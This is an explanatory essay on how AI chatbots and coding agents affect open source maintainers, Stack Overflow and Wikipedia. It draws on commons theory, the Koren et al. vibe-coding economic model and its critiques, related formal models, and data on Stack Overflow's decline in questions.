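# AI Agents and the Volunteer Commons: Open Source, Q&amp;A Sites and Open Data

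## Free software, Q&amp;A sites and open data as commons

Free and open source software is software that anyone may use, change and republish. Question-and-answer (Q&A) sites such as Stack Overflow collect solutions to practical problems, and open data projects such as Wikipedia publish text and facts for anyone to reuse. Volunteers do much of the work on all three. Companies that build AI systems depend on the resulting code, answers and articles to train their models, and the finished systems retrieve new information and install software from the same sites. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers, site operators and volunteers have argued over whether AI is gradually weakening these resources and, if so, which parts of them.

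Much of that argument uses terms from the study of commons, which are resources that a community shares and maintains under its own rules. The classic examples are pastures and fisheries. Software and encyclopedias differ from these in an important way, because copying them does not use them up.

### Who makes them and who pays

One example of free software is curl, a program and code library that moves data between computers over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, a Swedish developer, has led the project since the 1990s. As maintainer, he reviews changes, fixes bugs and publishes releases. Many other people have fixed a bug or added a feature, often only once. GitHub, which Microsoft owns and pays for, hosts the code. Curl is also a package, meaning published software that other programs install and build on. Many packages reach their users through a registry, a download service for one programming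 language. GitHub owns npm, the registry for JavaScript, and the nonprofit Python Software Foundation runs PyPI, the registry for Python. Contributors get a tool that does what they need and a public record of their work that employers can read. Occasionally, one gets sponsorship or a job.

A much-read question on Stack Overflow is how to undo the latest saved change in Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code. Volunteers wrote the answers, other volunteers corrected them, and readers voted the best ones to the top. Each vote earns the writer reputation points, and writers with enough points gain powers such as editing other people's posts. A company owns the servers and earns its money from advertising and products for businesses.

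Wikipedia's article on photosynthesis has no byline. Editors wrote it a passage at a time, argued over the wording on its discussion page, and still watch it for vandalism. The Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit funded mainly by donations, pays for the servers. The editors are unpaid and get little recognition beyond some standing among other editors.

Economists were puzzled for a while that people do all this without a boss or a price. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler gave an influential explanation in 2002, which Williams (2026) retells for scientists in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*. Some information goods need many small pieces of specialised knowledge, and loose groups can assemble those more efficiently than firms or markets. Every successful group of this kind also has a step where someone accepts or rejects contributions. In open source that step is the pull request,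 a proposed change that a maintainer must merge or turn down.

### What copying cannot use up, and what can run out

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its provider can keep people out at a reasonable cost. Doughnuts are both. In the introduction to a book on knowledge as a commons, Hess and Ostrom (2007) class useful knowledge and sunsets as public goods, which are neither rival nor excludable. Common-pool resources, such as libraries and irrigation systems, are rival but hard to keep people out of.

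By this test, curl's code is a public good, because a million downloads leave it unchanged. The same is true of the Git answer and the photosynthesis article. Hess and Ostrom add that the theory of relativity is a public good, but a printed book explaining it is a private one, because two readers cannot both take the same copy home. A similar distinction applies to digital text, because reading it does not use it up but the server that delivers it has limited capacity.

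Server capacity fits the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's definition of a common-pool resource. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) described a natural or man-made system large enough to make it costly, though not impossible, to exclude people from its benefits. Her examples included fishing grounds, bridges and shared mainframe computers. She distinguished the system from the units that people take out of it, such as tons of fish or, for a computer, processing time. A renewable system lasts as long as people withdraw units no faster, on average, than it replaces them.

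A maintainer's time is much the same. An hour spent on one person's bug report can't be spent on another's, and a project that invites the public to report bugs cannot easily exclude people.

The inflow of new contributors is different because no one withdraws it. It works more like the replacement rate in Ostrom's scheme, because maintainers retire, editors lose interest, and somebody has to take over. The inflow can dry up without any overuse when people who would once have come across a project and joined no longer do, a case that the familiar story of the overgrazed pasture doesn't cover.

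### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

In "The Tragedy of the Commons," published in *Science* in 1968, the biologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal gets the whole gain from it but bears only a share of the damage from overgrazing, so every herder keeps adding animals until the pasture fails.

Ostrom modelled the dilemma as a game between two herders on a meadow that can feed *L* animals for a season. If each grazes *L*/2, each earns 10 units of profit. If both graze as many as they can sell, both earn nothing. If only one holds back, that herder loses 1 and the other earns 11. Each herder therefore does better by overgrazing, earning 11 instead of 10 if the other holds back and 0 instead of −1 if the other overgrazes. Two sensible herders both earn nothing, though they could have earned 10 each.

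Hardin and many who followed saw two solutions, private ownership or state control. If the state fines every overgrazer 2 units, overgrazing beside a restrained neighbour brings 9 instead of 11, while restraint still brings 10, so both herders hold back. Ostrom pointed out that this assumes an authority that watches everyone at no cost and never makes a mistake. If the authority fines some of the innocent and misses some of the guilty, restraint is the better choice only when the chance of a fine for the guilty exceeds the chance of a fine for the innocent by more than one half. An inspector who judges both kinds of herder correctly 70 percent of the time is not accurate enough to prevent overgrazing. Any project that wants to penalise careless contributions but can only guess which ones are careless has the same problem.

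Ostrom's larger reply was empirical. She gathered field studies of shared resources that had lasted for generations, among them Swiss and Japanese mountain meadows and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines, and compared them with cases that had failed. The prisoners in the textbook dilemma cannot change the rules of their game. Villagers often can, and in the lasting cases they had. Specific rules varied a great deal from place to place, but Ostrom found eight features that the durable arrangements tended to share:

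1. Clear boundaries mark the resource and the people who may draw on it.
2. Rules about taking suit local conditions and match the rules about contributing labour, materials or money.
3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors check the resource and its users, and are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Rule-breakers face penalties that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence.
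6. Users and officials have quick, cheap, local ways to settle disputes.
7. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, governance works in several nested layers.

She called the list "still quite speculative" and declined to say that any item was necessary. Her account of how the features work together is more instructive than the list. On Spanish canals where farmers take water in turns, the next farmer waits while the current one finishes, so each watches the other without extra effort. People follow the rules because they can see that others do, and a small fine is enough to get a neighbour who broke them once to comply again.

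Very little of that carries over automatically to a website. The farmers depended on one canal for their living and would meet again next week. Ostrom observed that fishers from nearby villages value future catches more than do the crews of large trawlers, who can move along the coast when the fish run out. A stranger who sends one change to a software project and never returns is more like the trawler crews, with less reason to care about the project's future. Checking the stranger's work also takes a lot of work, whereas the waiting farmer only had to look.

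### From pastures to knowledge

Hess and Ostrom repeated four objections to Hardin: the pasture in his story was open to anyone and unmanaged, its herders hardly communicated, they cared only for their immediate interest, and he allowed only two remedies. They were also cautious about Ostrom's principles, which came from small, homogeneous systems, and left it to further research whether those principles apply to something as large and mixed as the knowledge commons. They also noted that when new technology lets someone capture what nobody could capture before, a public good can become a common-pool resource that needs managing.

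Three American law professors, Strandburg, Frischmann and Madison (2017), then adapted the framework to knowledge in *The Knowledge Commons Framework*. They use "commons" to mean the way a community governs sharing, not the shared resource or the community itself. They list several ways in which knowledge differs from fish and water. People must create knowledge before they can share it, so a knowledge commons has to manage production as well as use. A lake has a natural boundary, but people create the boundaries around knowledge through licences, secrecy or patents. Community members come together through a shared interest rather than a shared location. Although knowledge can't be used up, it still depends on rival inputs such as time and money.

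Nadia Eghbal, who studied open source for the Ford Foundation and at GitHub, used that last observation to explain why maintainers burn out. (She now writes as Nadia Asparouhova, and in *An alternate ending to the tragedy of the commons* she describes Ostrom's book as transformative for her thinking.) Her own book, *Working in Public*, appeared in 2020, before AI agents were in use. Danco (2020), in *Making is Show Business now*, calls the situation her book describes an upside-down tragedy of the commons and quotes her diagnosis that the strain comes from "excessive participation from users vying for a maintainer's attention" and has little to do with how much code they consume.

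Eghbal sorts projects by whether their users and contributors are growing in number. Federations, such as Linux and Wikipedia, have many of both. Clubs, such as a Python library for astrophysicists, have many contributors for their size but few outside users. Toys have few of either. She is mainly interested in stadiums, where one or two developers maintain a project for a huge number of users. In *Learning from Open Source Communities* (Chokshi and Eghbal, 2022), an interview about the book, she traces their rise to GitHub, which gathered projects in one place with a standard way to contribute, and to package managers, which made it easy to build software out of many small parts. Packages shrank until one person could run each of them, while the number of users multiplied. Many of the new users had no ties to the project and left after asking for something.

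Eghbal's remedy is to let maintainers restrict who participates while they keep working in public and leave the code free. This protects maintainers' time but may turn away newcomers, including someone who would have taken over the project in five years. Her categories come from observing projects and talking to their developers, and they do not measure how common each type is. Her research does establish that reviewers were short of time well before anyone could blame AI.

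### A stock or a practice

In their position paper *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025) object to treating the digital commons as a resource for outsiders to extract. The group, which includes academics, policy-makers and people from organisations such as the Wikimedia Foundation, prefers the verb "commoning", meaning the continuing work of making, maintaining and protecting shared resources, together with the norms that the people doing this work have developed among themselves.

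The two pictures differ on what counts as damage. If everyone stopped writing on Stack Overflow tomorrow and the company kept the site online, the stock of answers would be intact but the practice would be over, and within a few years many of the answers would describe versions of software that nobody runs. The objection is right about this, which is a reason to distrust any measure that only counts pages or downloads. But scarcity still matters, because upkeep takes time and money, and both can run out. Noroozian and colleagues themselves compare the conduct of AI developers to the tragedy of the commons when they discuss who bears the burden.

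### Four ways AI touches these resources

Arguments about AI and the commons often conflate several activities that use different resources. The best known is training, in which a developer builds an AI model from text and code collected by crawlers, programs that fetch web pages in bulk. The copying leaves the originals untouched, so the direct cost to the host is the bandwidth. Volunteers more often object to how the material is used. Williams cites estimates by Kandpal and Raffel that training material would be the largest cost of a major model if developers had to pay for most of it, and compares the result to enclosure, the process by which English landowners turned common fields into private property between about 1600 and 1800. The comparison is incomplete, as Williams acknowledges. Commoners could no longer graze cows on a field they had lost, but anyone can still read a Wikipedia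 article after a company has trained on it. Access does shrink if hosts respond by blocking crawlers, and Noroozian and colleagues warn that tools aimed at AI crawlers also block researchers and web archives.

Fetching happens later, whenever a chatbot looks up a page to answer a question or an AI agent downloads documentation and software while it works. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a package installer. Every request uses some server capacity, and Wikimedia has reported that crawler traffic already strains its service to human readers.

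AI can also replace human visits to a site. Someone who gets an answer from a chatbot has no reason to open the site it came from. This slightly reduces the load on the server, but the site loses a person who might have voted, corrected a mistake, seen an appeal for donations or become a regular. Noroozian and colleagues see a risk of undersupply in this, and point to the fall in activity on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release. This is the channel that affects the inflow of contributors, and ordinary chatbots are enough to cause it, even without agents.

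In the last channel, which runs in the opposite direction, people use AI to write pull requests, bug reports or encyclopedia edits and submit them. Some of this is useful. Noroozian and colleagues expect AI to help with translation and with cataloguing large collections. But each contribution needs a reviewer. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, treat reviewers' time and expertise as a finite shared resource. They see Hardin's imbalance in AI slop, which looks competent and takes little effort to produce but a lot to check. They argue that contributors who verify their changes improve the project, while those who don't leave the verifying to somebody else. Better models may shorten each review, but as long as a human has to approve part of the work, total review time grows with the number of contributions. Baltes and colleagues propose adapting Ostrom's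 eight principles into rules for software projects.

An invented but ordinary example shows how the channels meet. A developer asks a coding agent to add a calendar export to a small web application. The model behind the agent learned to program partly from public code and Stack Overflow answers. The agent finds a package that writes calendar files, reads the documentation on the project's website and installs the package from npm, sending several requests to servers that other people pay for. Then the program crashes with an obscure error about time zones. A few years ago, the developer would have pasted the message into a search engine, landed on a Stack Overflow page and perhaps left a vote or a comment. Now the agent fixes the error in seconds using what the model has learned, and the developer may not hear about it. The developer also doesn't see the package's website, which asks for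 sponsors.

While testing the export, the agent finds that the package itself mishandles the switch to summer time. It writes a fix and, with the developer's permission, opens a pull request. If the developer has read the change and the agent has added a test that fails without it, the maintainer can merge a real improvement after a short review. If nobody has checked the change, the maintainer has to work out whether the bug exists, whether the change fixes it and what else it might break, and the stranger who submitted it may not be able to answer questions about the code.

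## An economic model of open source under AI agents

The agent in the calendar example brought the package a new user, but that user never visited the website where the maintainer asks for sponsors. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model of what happens when people commonly use free software this way. In vibe coding, as the paper defines it, an AI agent selects and assembles packages for someone who often doesn't read the documentation, report bugs or otherwise deal with the maintainers. In the model, if maintainers are rewarded only through direct contact with users, developers start fewer projects and publish fewer packages, and users end up worse off even though the agents make them more productive.

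The paper, which appeared in January 2026, is theoretical and takes its parameter values from other research. Its percentages depend on its assumptions, so the steps in its argument matter more than the headline figures.

### From an idea to a published package

In the model, a developer first pays a cost Φ to build a project without knowing how good it will be. The project's quality *q* is drawn at random from a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a value *x* is *x*^(−γ). With γ = 3, one project in eight is at least twice as good as the worst possible one, and one in a thousand is at least ten times as good. The developer sees the quality and then decides whether to publish. Publishing costs a further τ for packaging and sharing.

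The return comes from users, each of whom picks one package. A package's share of users is proportional to *q*^σ, where σ measures how readily people switch between packages. At σ = 1.5, a package twice as good attracts about 2.8 times as many users. If each user is worth π to the developer, the package earns π times its share of users. The developer publishes when that covers τ, so weaker projects stay private. New developers keep entering until the expected profit from publishing equals Φ.

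With these values, the average published package earns twice the sharing cost τ. The number of users is fixed and together they bring in π, so the number of published packages is π/(2τ). If the reward per user falls by 70 percent, so does the number of packages.

Φ depends on the other packages because developers build new software from existing software. A larger and better supply of packages makes the next project cheaper to develop. Koren and colleagues give existing software a weight β of one third in production and human labour the remaining two thirds. This feedback amplifies shocks, so a 1 percent cut in π reduces the number of projects started by about 1.25 percent.

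### Direct and AI-mediated use

Having picked a package, the user chooses between working with it directly and leaving it to an AI agent. The agent's productivity relative to direct use is ζ, and people differ in which way of working suits them. The share who choose the agent is

*v* = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ)

where θ measures how easily people switch between the two ways of working. When the agent is exactly as productive as direct use, half of the users choose it. With θ = 3, an agent about a third more productive attracts 70 percent. Having the extra option multiplies the average user's benefit from a package of given quality by

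*u* = (1 − *v*)^(−1/θ)

which is about 1.49 when *v* is 0.7. Developers use packages too, so the same multiplier lowers their building costs, by about 12 percent in this example.

The loss to maintainers comes from one further assumption. Only direct users reward the developer, so the reward per user falls from its old level π₀ to

π = π₀(1 − *v*).

Koren and colleagues distinguish two stages. In the short run, developers have adopted AI but their packages' users still read the documentation and visit the websites, so the reward stays at π₀. Building is cheaper, so more developers enter. With *v* at 0.7, the number of projects started rises by 16 percent, while average quality and user welfare rise by 5 percent. The number of published packages doesn't change, because more competition raises the quality a project needs to attract enough users, and the extra projects remain unpublished.

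There is some evidence of a surge in building. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether organisations will replace purchased software with their own, found that public software creation rose sharply around early 2025. It cites the Koren model as a reason to measure continued use and maintenance as well as the number of new projects.

In the long run users switch as well, and the reward falls. Every outcome is then a power of (1 − *v*), the share of users who still have direct contact. Writing η for 1 − β/γ, the results are:

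| Outcome | Exponent of (1 − *v*) | Exponent in the example | Level when *v* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects started (entry) | 1 + β(1/σ − 1/θ)/η | 1.125 | 26% of baseline |
| Packages published (variety) | 1 | 1 | 30% |
| Average quality | β(1/σ − 1/θ)/(γη) | 0.042 | 95% |
| User welfare | (1/σ − 1/θ)(1 + β/(γη)) | 0.375 | 64% |

Quality hardly changes because two effects nearly cancel out. A lower reward makes developers pickier about what they publish, but with fewer rivals a mediocre project can find enough users. Welfare is the product of quality (0.95), the convenience of the agents (1.49) and variety (0.45). The convenience raises each user's welfare by almost half, but the smaller choice of packages more than offsets that gain.

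These curves are smooth and have no tipping point. If 29 percent of users went through agents, welfare would be 88 percent of its baseline. Koren and colleagues use the word "collapse" for the case in which nearly everyone has switched to agents and people who use agents contribute nothing.

### What the 84 percent refers to

Maintainers could lose some income per user without any fall in the number of new projects, because AI also makes building cheaper. To find out how much, Koren and colleagues compare how strongly entry responds to the reward and to the productivity multiplier. With the example's values, entry is proportional to π^1.25 × *u*^0.375. Keeping it at its old level therefore requires π/π₀ to be at least *u*^(−0.3), which is the same as (1 − *v*)^0.1. The general form of the bound is

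π/π₀ ≥ (1 − *v*)^ω, where ω = (1/θ) / (1/β + 1/σ − 1/γ).

At *v* = 0.7 the right-hand side is 0.887, so the reward per user can fall by at most about 11 percent, but under the old way of earning it falls by 70 percent.

The next step divides the reward by source. A share α of the old reward comes from sources that don't depend on how people use the package, such as foundation grants or enterprise licences. The rest depends on use, and someone who works through an agent brings in a fraction 1 − ρ of what a direct user does. The new reward, relative to the old one, is then

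π/π₀ = 1 − (1 − α)ρ*v*.

For this to reach 0.887, (1 − α)ρ can be at most 0.16, which gives the 84 percent figure in two cases. If people who work through agents contribute nothing, α must be at least 0.84, so at least 84 percent of the per-user reward that developers earned before vibe coding must have come from sources that the switch does not affect. If all of the reward depends on use, each person who works through an agent must bring in at least 84 percent of what a direct user does. Both percentages measure rewards, not shares of packages or maintainers. In the first case, the unaffected sources would make up about 95 percent of the reward left after the switch.

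The bound also protects the number of projects started, which is a much stricter goal than keeping users as well off as before. In the same equations, user welfare does not fall as long as π/π₀ is at least (1 − *v*)^(σ/θ), which is 0.55 in the example. An α of only 0.35 would be enough to meet that condition. The reward and the number of packages would both be 45 percent lower, but the agents' convenience would make up for the loss to users.

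### Too few packages rather than too many users

In this model, an extra user takes nothing from anyone, unlike an extra animal on Hardin's pasture. A direct user even helps the others by giving developers a reason to publish. The only crowding is among packages, which compete for users.

In the model, open source is a public good that is underprovided even before AI arrives. Developers weigh their costs against π, the part of a user's benefit that reaches them through reputation, donations or sales. As long as π is less than the whole benefit, they start fewer projects than would be best for everyone. The shortfall is very large in the calibrated model, where development costs are about a thousandth of the value that users receive. AI-mediated use widens the shortfall by reducing π. Someone who hands a package to an agent gains convenience and ignores the small loss to the maintainer, but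 together these losses reduce the number of packages available to everyone.

The model therefore also supports a different remedy, which is to raise the reward or subsidise the cost of building. Koren and colleagues suggest, among other things, that AI platforms share subscription revenue with maintainers. A quota on downloads would not make the code more plentiful or the maintainer better paid.

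Reviewers' time does behave like a pasture, so it needs a different model. *You can contribute if you* (2026), an analysis of open source projects' policies on AI contributions, treats review as an investment under uncertainty with limited capacity. Maintainers decide what to review using signals such as a tidy description or a plausible patch, which are less informative now that AI can produce them easily. In that setting, it makes sense to limit the scope of contributions, require prior discussion and throttle submissions. None of this appears in the Koren model, where contact with users is purely a benefit. The overloaded maintainers of Eghbal's stadiums might be relieved to lose some of that contact.

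### How far the result depends on its inputs

Koren and colleagues take their value for σ, about 1.5, from Clements and Ohashi's study of how the variety of video games affected demand for consoles, because no direct estimate exists for open source. They expect packages to be harder to substitute than games, which would make 1.5 an upper limit and the true losses larger. Databases may be harder to substitute, but programmers can often choose between several similar libraries for a common task such as handling dates.

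The other inputs are somewhat closer to the subject. The distribution of stars on GitHub, which users give to projects they like, implies that γ is about twice σ. The values for θ rest partly on field experiments in which AI coding assistants, rather than autonomous agents, raised productivity by 26 to 56 percent. Nobody has measured *v* as the model defines it. Koren and colleagues cite an estimate by Daniotti and co-authors that the share of Python functions written by AI rose from almost zero to 29 percent within two years, but a developer can let AI write a function and still read the documentation of every package it uses.

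The rows below apply the same formulas to other values to show which results are sensitive to the values chosen. In every row, 70 percent of use goes through agents and γ is twice σ. The last two columns give the share α of the old reward that must be independent of use if agents' users contribute nothing.

| Values | Entry | Variety | User welfare | α needed to keep entry | α needed to keep welfare |
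|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example: β 1/3, σ 1.5, θ 3 | 26% | 30% | 64% | 84% | 35% |
| σ = 1.2 | 24% | 30% | 50% | 84% | 45% |
| σ = 2 | 28% | 30% | 80% | 83% | 21% |
| θ = 4 | 25% | 30% | 57% | 88% | 48% |
| β = 2/3 | 21% | 30% | 60% | 72% | 35% |

The video-game estimate strongly affects the result for users' welfare but barely changes the 84 percent figure. Users would gain from the switch if σ were larger than θ, but Koren and colleagues assume that it isn't. Variety stays at 30 percent throughout because it follows directly from the assumption about rewards. If 30 percent of users reward developers, 30 percent of the packages remain.

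A more serious weakness is that the model lets AI save work only by making packages easier to use and combine, which affects only the part of the building cost with weight β. The price of human labour and the cost of publishing stay the same. But coding agents now write much of the new code, and they can draft the documentation too. If the labour cost of building fell to about a sixth of its old level, then under the model's equations entry and user welfare would both return to their original levels, despite the 70 percent loss of reward. Variety would recover only if τ fell as well. Whether labour costs have fallen that far for software good enough to publish is an empirical question, but the 12 percent saving in the example looks low for agents that can finish a day's work.

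The model also compares two settled states without estimating how long the move between them takes, and it assumes that a package keeps its quality after publication. But a package without a maintainer gets worse as the software around it changes, so a loss of motivation could damage existing packages long before it reduced the number of new ones.

### Maintainers who were never paid by users

Much of the criticism concerns the link between users and rewards. The blog post *Will vibe coding kill open source* argues that the projects that do make money rely on corporate sponsorship, support licences or grants, which have little to do with whether a random user reads the documentation. It concedes that many developers work for recognition and the satisfaction of seeing others use what they wrote, and that vibe coding does weaken these motives.

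The concession brings the two sides closer than the papers' titles suggest. Koren and colleagues ask readers to interpret the reward broadly, so that it includes being discovered by other developers and finding a job. On that reading, the two sides disagree about how much of the total reward depends on contact. They set that share at 100 percent in their headline case, which is surely too high for open source in general.

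Large companies have a different motive. According to *Open source vs the invisible hand* (2026), an essay on economists' attempts to explain free software, firms give away the layer next to the one where they make money, so that nobody else can charge them for it. This explains projects like React, the interface library that Meta funds. Such projects lose little if fewer people visit their websites. According to the essay, this motive doesn't explain the many libraries with a single maintainer and no related business, which make up most of what an npm installation pulls in.

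Some of those maintainers wrote the code because they needed it or enjoyed writing it. These benefits don't rise with the number of users, so they don't belong in π. In the model, they reduce the cost of building. Someone who has already solved a problem at work needs only a reason to publish the solution, and if they enjoy publishing, the cutoff disappears and even mediocre code goes online. The model fits best where the maintainer depends on users' attention, such as a developer who sells consulting through the project's website, a student building a reputation, or a company like Tailwind Labs, which advertises paid products in its documentation. Volunteers who write for themselves depend less on attention at the start, though they may still need encouragement to answer bug reports years later.

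Whitacre (2026), in *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money*, objects to the title more than to the economics. Whitacre, who then worked for the software company Sentry and helps run two schemes to fund open source, agrees that attention-based businesses are in trouble and that maintainers need new sources of money. But Whitacre argues that open source is a way for a community to develop software, and that it can outlive one kind of business built alongside it. Whitacre's main example is OpenClaw, a project that Peter Steinberger built by vibe coding and that became the 14th most popular on GitHub within three months. OpenClaw is good evidence that AI can help someone start a successful project, which fits the model's short-run case. But one project's popularity can't show whether thousands of obscure libraries will still have maintainers in the long run.

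The model also assumes that agents keep using packages. *Software Supply Chains are Dead* (2026) describes the alternative, in which an agent writes the needed function from scratch inside the user's project. This becomes attractive when a program needs only a narrow, stable part of a package, or when the package brings in further dependencies and security risks. The paper cites the security company Sonatype, which counted more than 1.23 million known malicious open source packages, over 454,000 of them first identified in 2025.

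The comparison that Malo and colleagues set out for purchased software also applies to open-source packages. Replacing a package with new code is worthwhile only if the costs of writing, checking, moving to, running and maintaining that code, plus the expected cost of failures, are lower than the costs of using the existing package. A small text-formatting function might easily meet this condition, but a cryptography library probably would not. Where regenerating the code costs less, users lose less from the disappearance of packages than the Koren model implies, but maintainers lose more, because usage-based payments don't reach someone whose package nobody installs.

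The research has continued since January. A press article quoted in the forum thread *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party* describes the Koren group's experiments with six coding models on whether downloads and contact with maintainers diverge.

### Other models of AI and shared knowledge

Dario Taraborelli described the basic idea in 2015 as a "paradox of reuse". *Good Question!* (2026), a paper on feedback in online communities, summarises it this way: the more useful a platform's content is to outside systems, the less reason people have to visit the platform and join in. Several groups have since formalised related ideas and reached different conclusions.

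Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model learning rather than pay in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. An investor, for instance, has to understand bonds and know how much risk he or she can bear. Effort produces both kinds of knowledge at once, and each person's effort adds a little to what the community knows. An AI agent that gives good personal advice improves each person's decisions today, but it also makes effort less worthwhile, so the community accumulates less general knowledge for the future.

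Unlike the smooth decline in the Koren model, this can end in a trap. If people cut their effort sharply when advice improves, the economy can have two stable states, one rich in general knowledge and one with none. More accurate AI makes it easier to fall into the state with none, and beyond some level of accuracy that is the only possible outcome. Welfare generally rises with accuracy at first and then falls, so the best agent is not the most accurate one. Acemoglu and colleagues consider deliberately making the AI's advice less accurate. Better pooling of what humans have learned always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. If AI can generate some new knowledge, the worse state retains some general knowledge.

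The Koren model's outcome depends on how strongly people respond. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), an appraisal of the model, stresses that professional norms, curiosity or obligation can keep effort up, which would make the catastrophic outcome unlikely. Volunteers with these motives fit poorly into the model, but they may be the reason a commons survives. Their numbers could still shrink if newcomers never acquire the habit of contributing.

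*Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024) models competition between a chatbot and a question-and-answer forum. The chatbot's answers go out of date unless its owner pays to retrain it, and the forum improves as more people use it. In the paper's worked example, everyone starts out using the chatbot. It is worth 3 to each user when newly trained, and its value halves every round without retraining. The forum would be worth 1 to each user if everyone used it. If the owner never retrains the chatbot, users' total benefit is higher than it would have been without the chatbot through round six, but lower after that, because they are left with outdated answers and a depleted forum.

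In the same example, however, an owner who follows the revenue-maximising schedule retrains in seven of the 20 rounds, and users end up better off than if the chatbot had never existed. Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that under other conditions the most profitable schedule leaves users worse off, because an owner can retrain rarely and still keep most of the traffic once the forum has weakened. The forum in their model can't respond by changing its rules or selling its data.

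*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) models a different kind of damage, in which AI systems trained on the output of earlier ones can lose accuracy and diversity. Using AI is sensible for each person, but the resulting text feeds back into training and makes the tool worse for everyone. This is closer to Hardin's commons than the Koren model is, because each use can degrade something that others share. The loss of welfare depends on how severe the degradation is and how strong an incentive people have to do the task without AI.

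The most hopeful result comes from *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), in which a chatbot provider suggests questions and a forum decides which to publish. The provider gains most from questions whose text its model predicts poorly, while the forum prefers questions that many people will view. In simulations with open models and real data from several Stack Exchange communities, both sides gained substantially, even when neither had full information about the other. The design forbids payments, to protect the community's trust and independence. The gains show that a forum can benefit from working with an AI company without charging it, as long as enough volunteers remain to answer the questions.

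## Stack Overflow before and after ChatGPT

By the autumn of 2026, volunteers on Stack Overflow had very few new questions to answer. Programmers posted 207,204 questions in March 2014, the busiest month in the site's history. In July 2026 they posted 1,442, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), a German report from late October, gives 1,019 for August and 969 for September, the latest full month it covers.

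OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and in that month the site still received 109,120 questions. The monthly number therefore roughly halved in the eight and a half years before ChatGPT and then fell by 99 percent in less than four. PPC Land's yearly totals show the same break:

| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (the peak year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
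| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

Most research on the causes is about chatbots. The most careful comparisons with other sites stop in 2023, before many programmers worked with AI agents, so they don't measure any further effect from agents.

### Why counts for the same month differ

Nearly all of these figures come from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a page where anyone can query the site's records. Stack Overflow's *Learn more about your site with the SE Data Explorer* (2016) describes it as a copy of the databases that the company updates weekly. The count for the current month is therefore always incomplete and looks low. When PPC Land checked in early August 2026, the count for August was 40 questions.

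The usual query also leaves out deleted questions, and deletion goes on for years. The count of questions asked in July 2026 had fallen from 1,442 to 1,175 by late October. A blog post, *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* (2026), gives 1,346 for the same month. The count for the 2014 peak is still shrinking too. *Data Intelligence Report* (simov-labs, 2026), which uses data ending in 2022, gives 209,224 questions for March 2014, about 2,000 more than the site shows now. Since old months have lost more posts than recent ones, the true fall is probably a little steeper than the published one. *Stack Overflow's forum is dead thanks to AI* (jpluimers, 2026) links to a separate table that includes deleted posts, and charts based on that table show higher counts.

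Deletion can't explain every gap between the counts, because some of the later ones are higher. KIberblick's figures for December 2025 and June 2026 are 4,166 and 1,705, while PPC Land had earlier reported 3,314 and 1,076. Neither outlet explains the increase. PPC Land reported that questions rose 34 percent from June to July 2026, but in the later figures they fell by almost a third over the same period. Small monthly changes in this series are therefore not worth interpreting.

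### Comparing Stack Overflow with four other sites

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimated how many questions would have disappeared even without ChatGPT, which a count alone can't show. They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected one.

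The study used four comparison sites where ChatGPT was then a poor substitute. Two were for programmers, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, although some people reached it through VPNs. The other two were Mathematics Stack Exchange, for university-level questions, and MathOverflow, for research mathematics. At the time, the free version of ChatGPT scored in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school mathematics exams.

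With invented numbers, the method works like this. If weekly posts on Stack Overflow drop from 100 to 70 while those on the comparison sites drop from 100 to 93, Stack Overflow has kept 70/93, or about 75 percent, of what the other sites would lead one to expect. The estimated effect is a fall of 25 percent, even though the raw fall is 30. The actual model applies this to every week and site at once:

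log(posts) = α + λ + β × treated + ε

α is the normal size of each site, and λ is whatever affected all the sites in a given week, such as a holiday. "Treated" equals one only for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release, β is the effect of the release, and ε is the remaining noise.

The data ran from January 2022 to May 2023, with 48 weeks before ChatGPT's release and 25 after it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues counted questions and answers together and found an average fall of 15 percent (β = −0.163), though the standard error is consistent with anything from roughly 5 to 25 percent. Separate weekly estimates showed the fall growing as more people took up ChatGPT, then levelling off at about 25 percent by the end of April 2023. In raw numbers, weekly posts fell from around 60,000 to 40,000 in six months, a drop that had previously taken almost three years.

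Questions alone fell by 10 percent on average, but this estimate was only marginally significant. The results held up when the researchers gave each site its own trend and when they used only data from 2019 onward. They regard the 25 percent estimate as a lower bound because ChatGPT probably reduced the number of questions on the comparison sites too.

They also asked whether only poor posts had gone. Readers can vote a post up or down, so the researchers took each post's score five weeks after publication. The share of questions with a negative score stayed flat, and they detected no effect on votes per post. Nor was the loss confined to beginners. Compared with the other Stack Exchange sites, posts changed as follows:

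| Author's earlier posts | Posts per week before ChatGPT | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,500 | −8% |
| 1 to 10 | almost 20,000 | −22% |
| 11 to 100 | about 17,500 | −22% |
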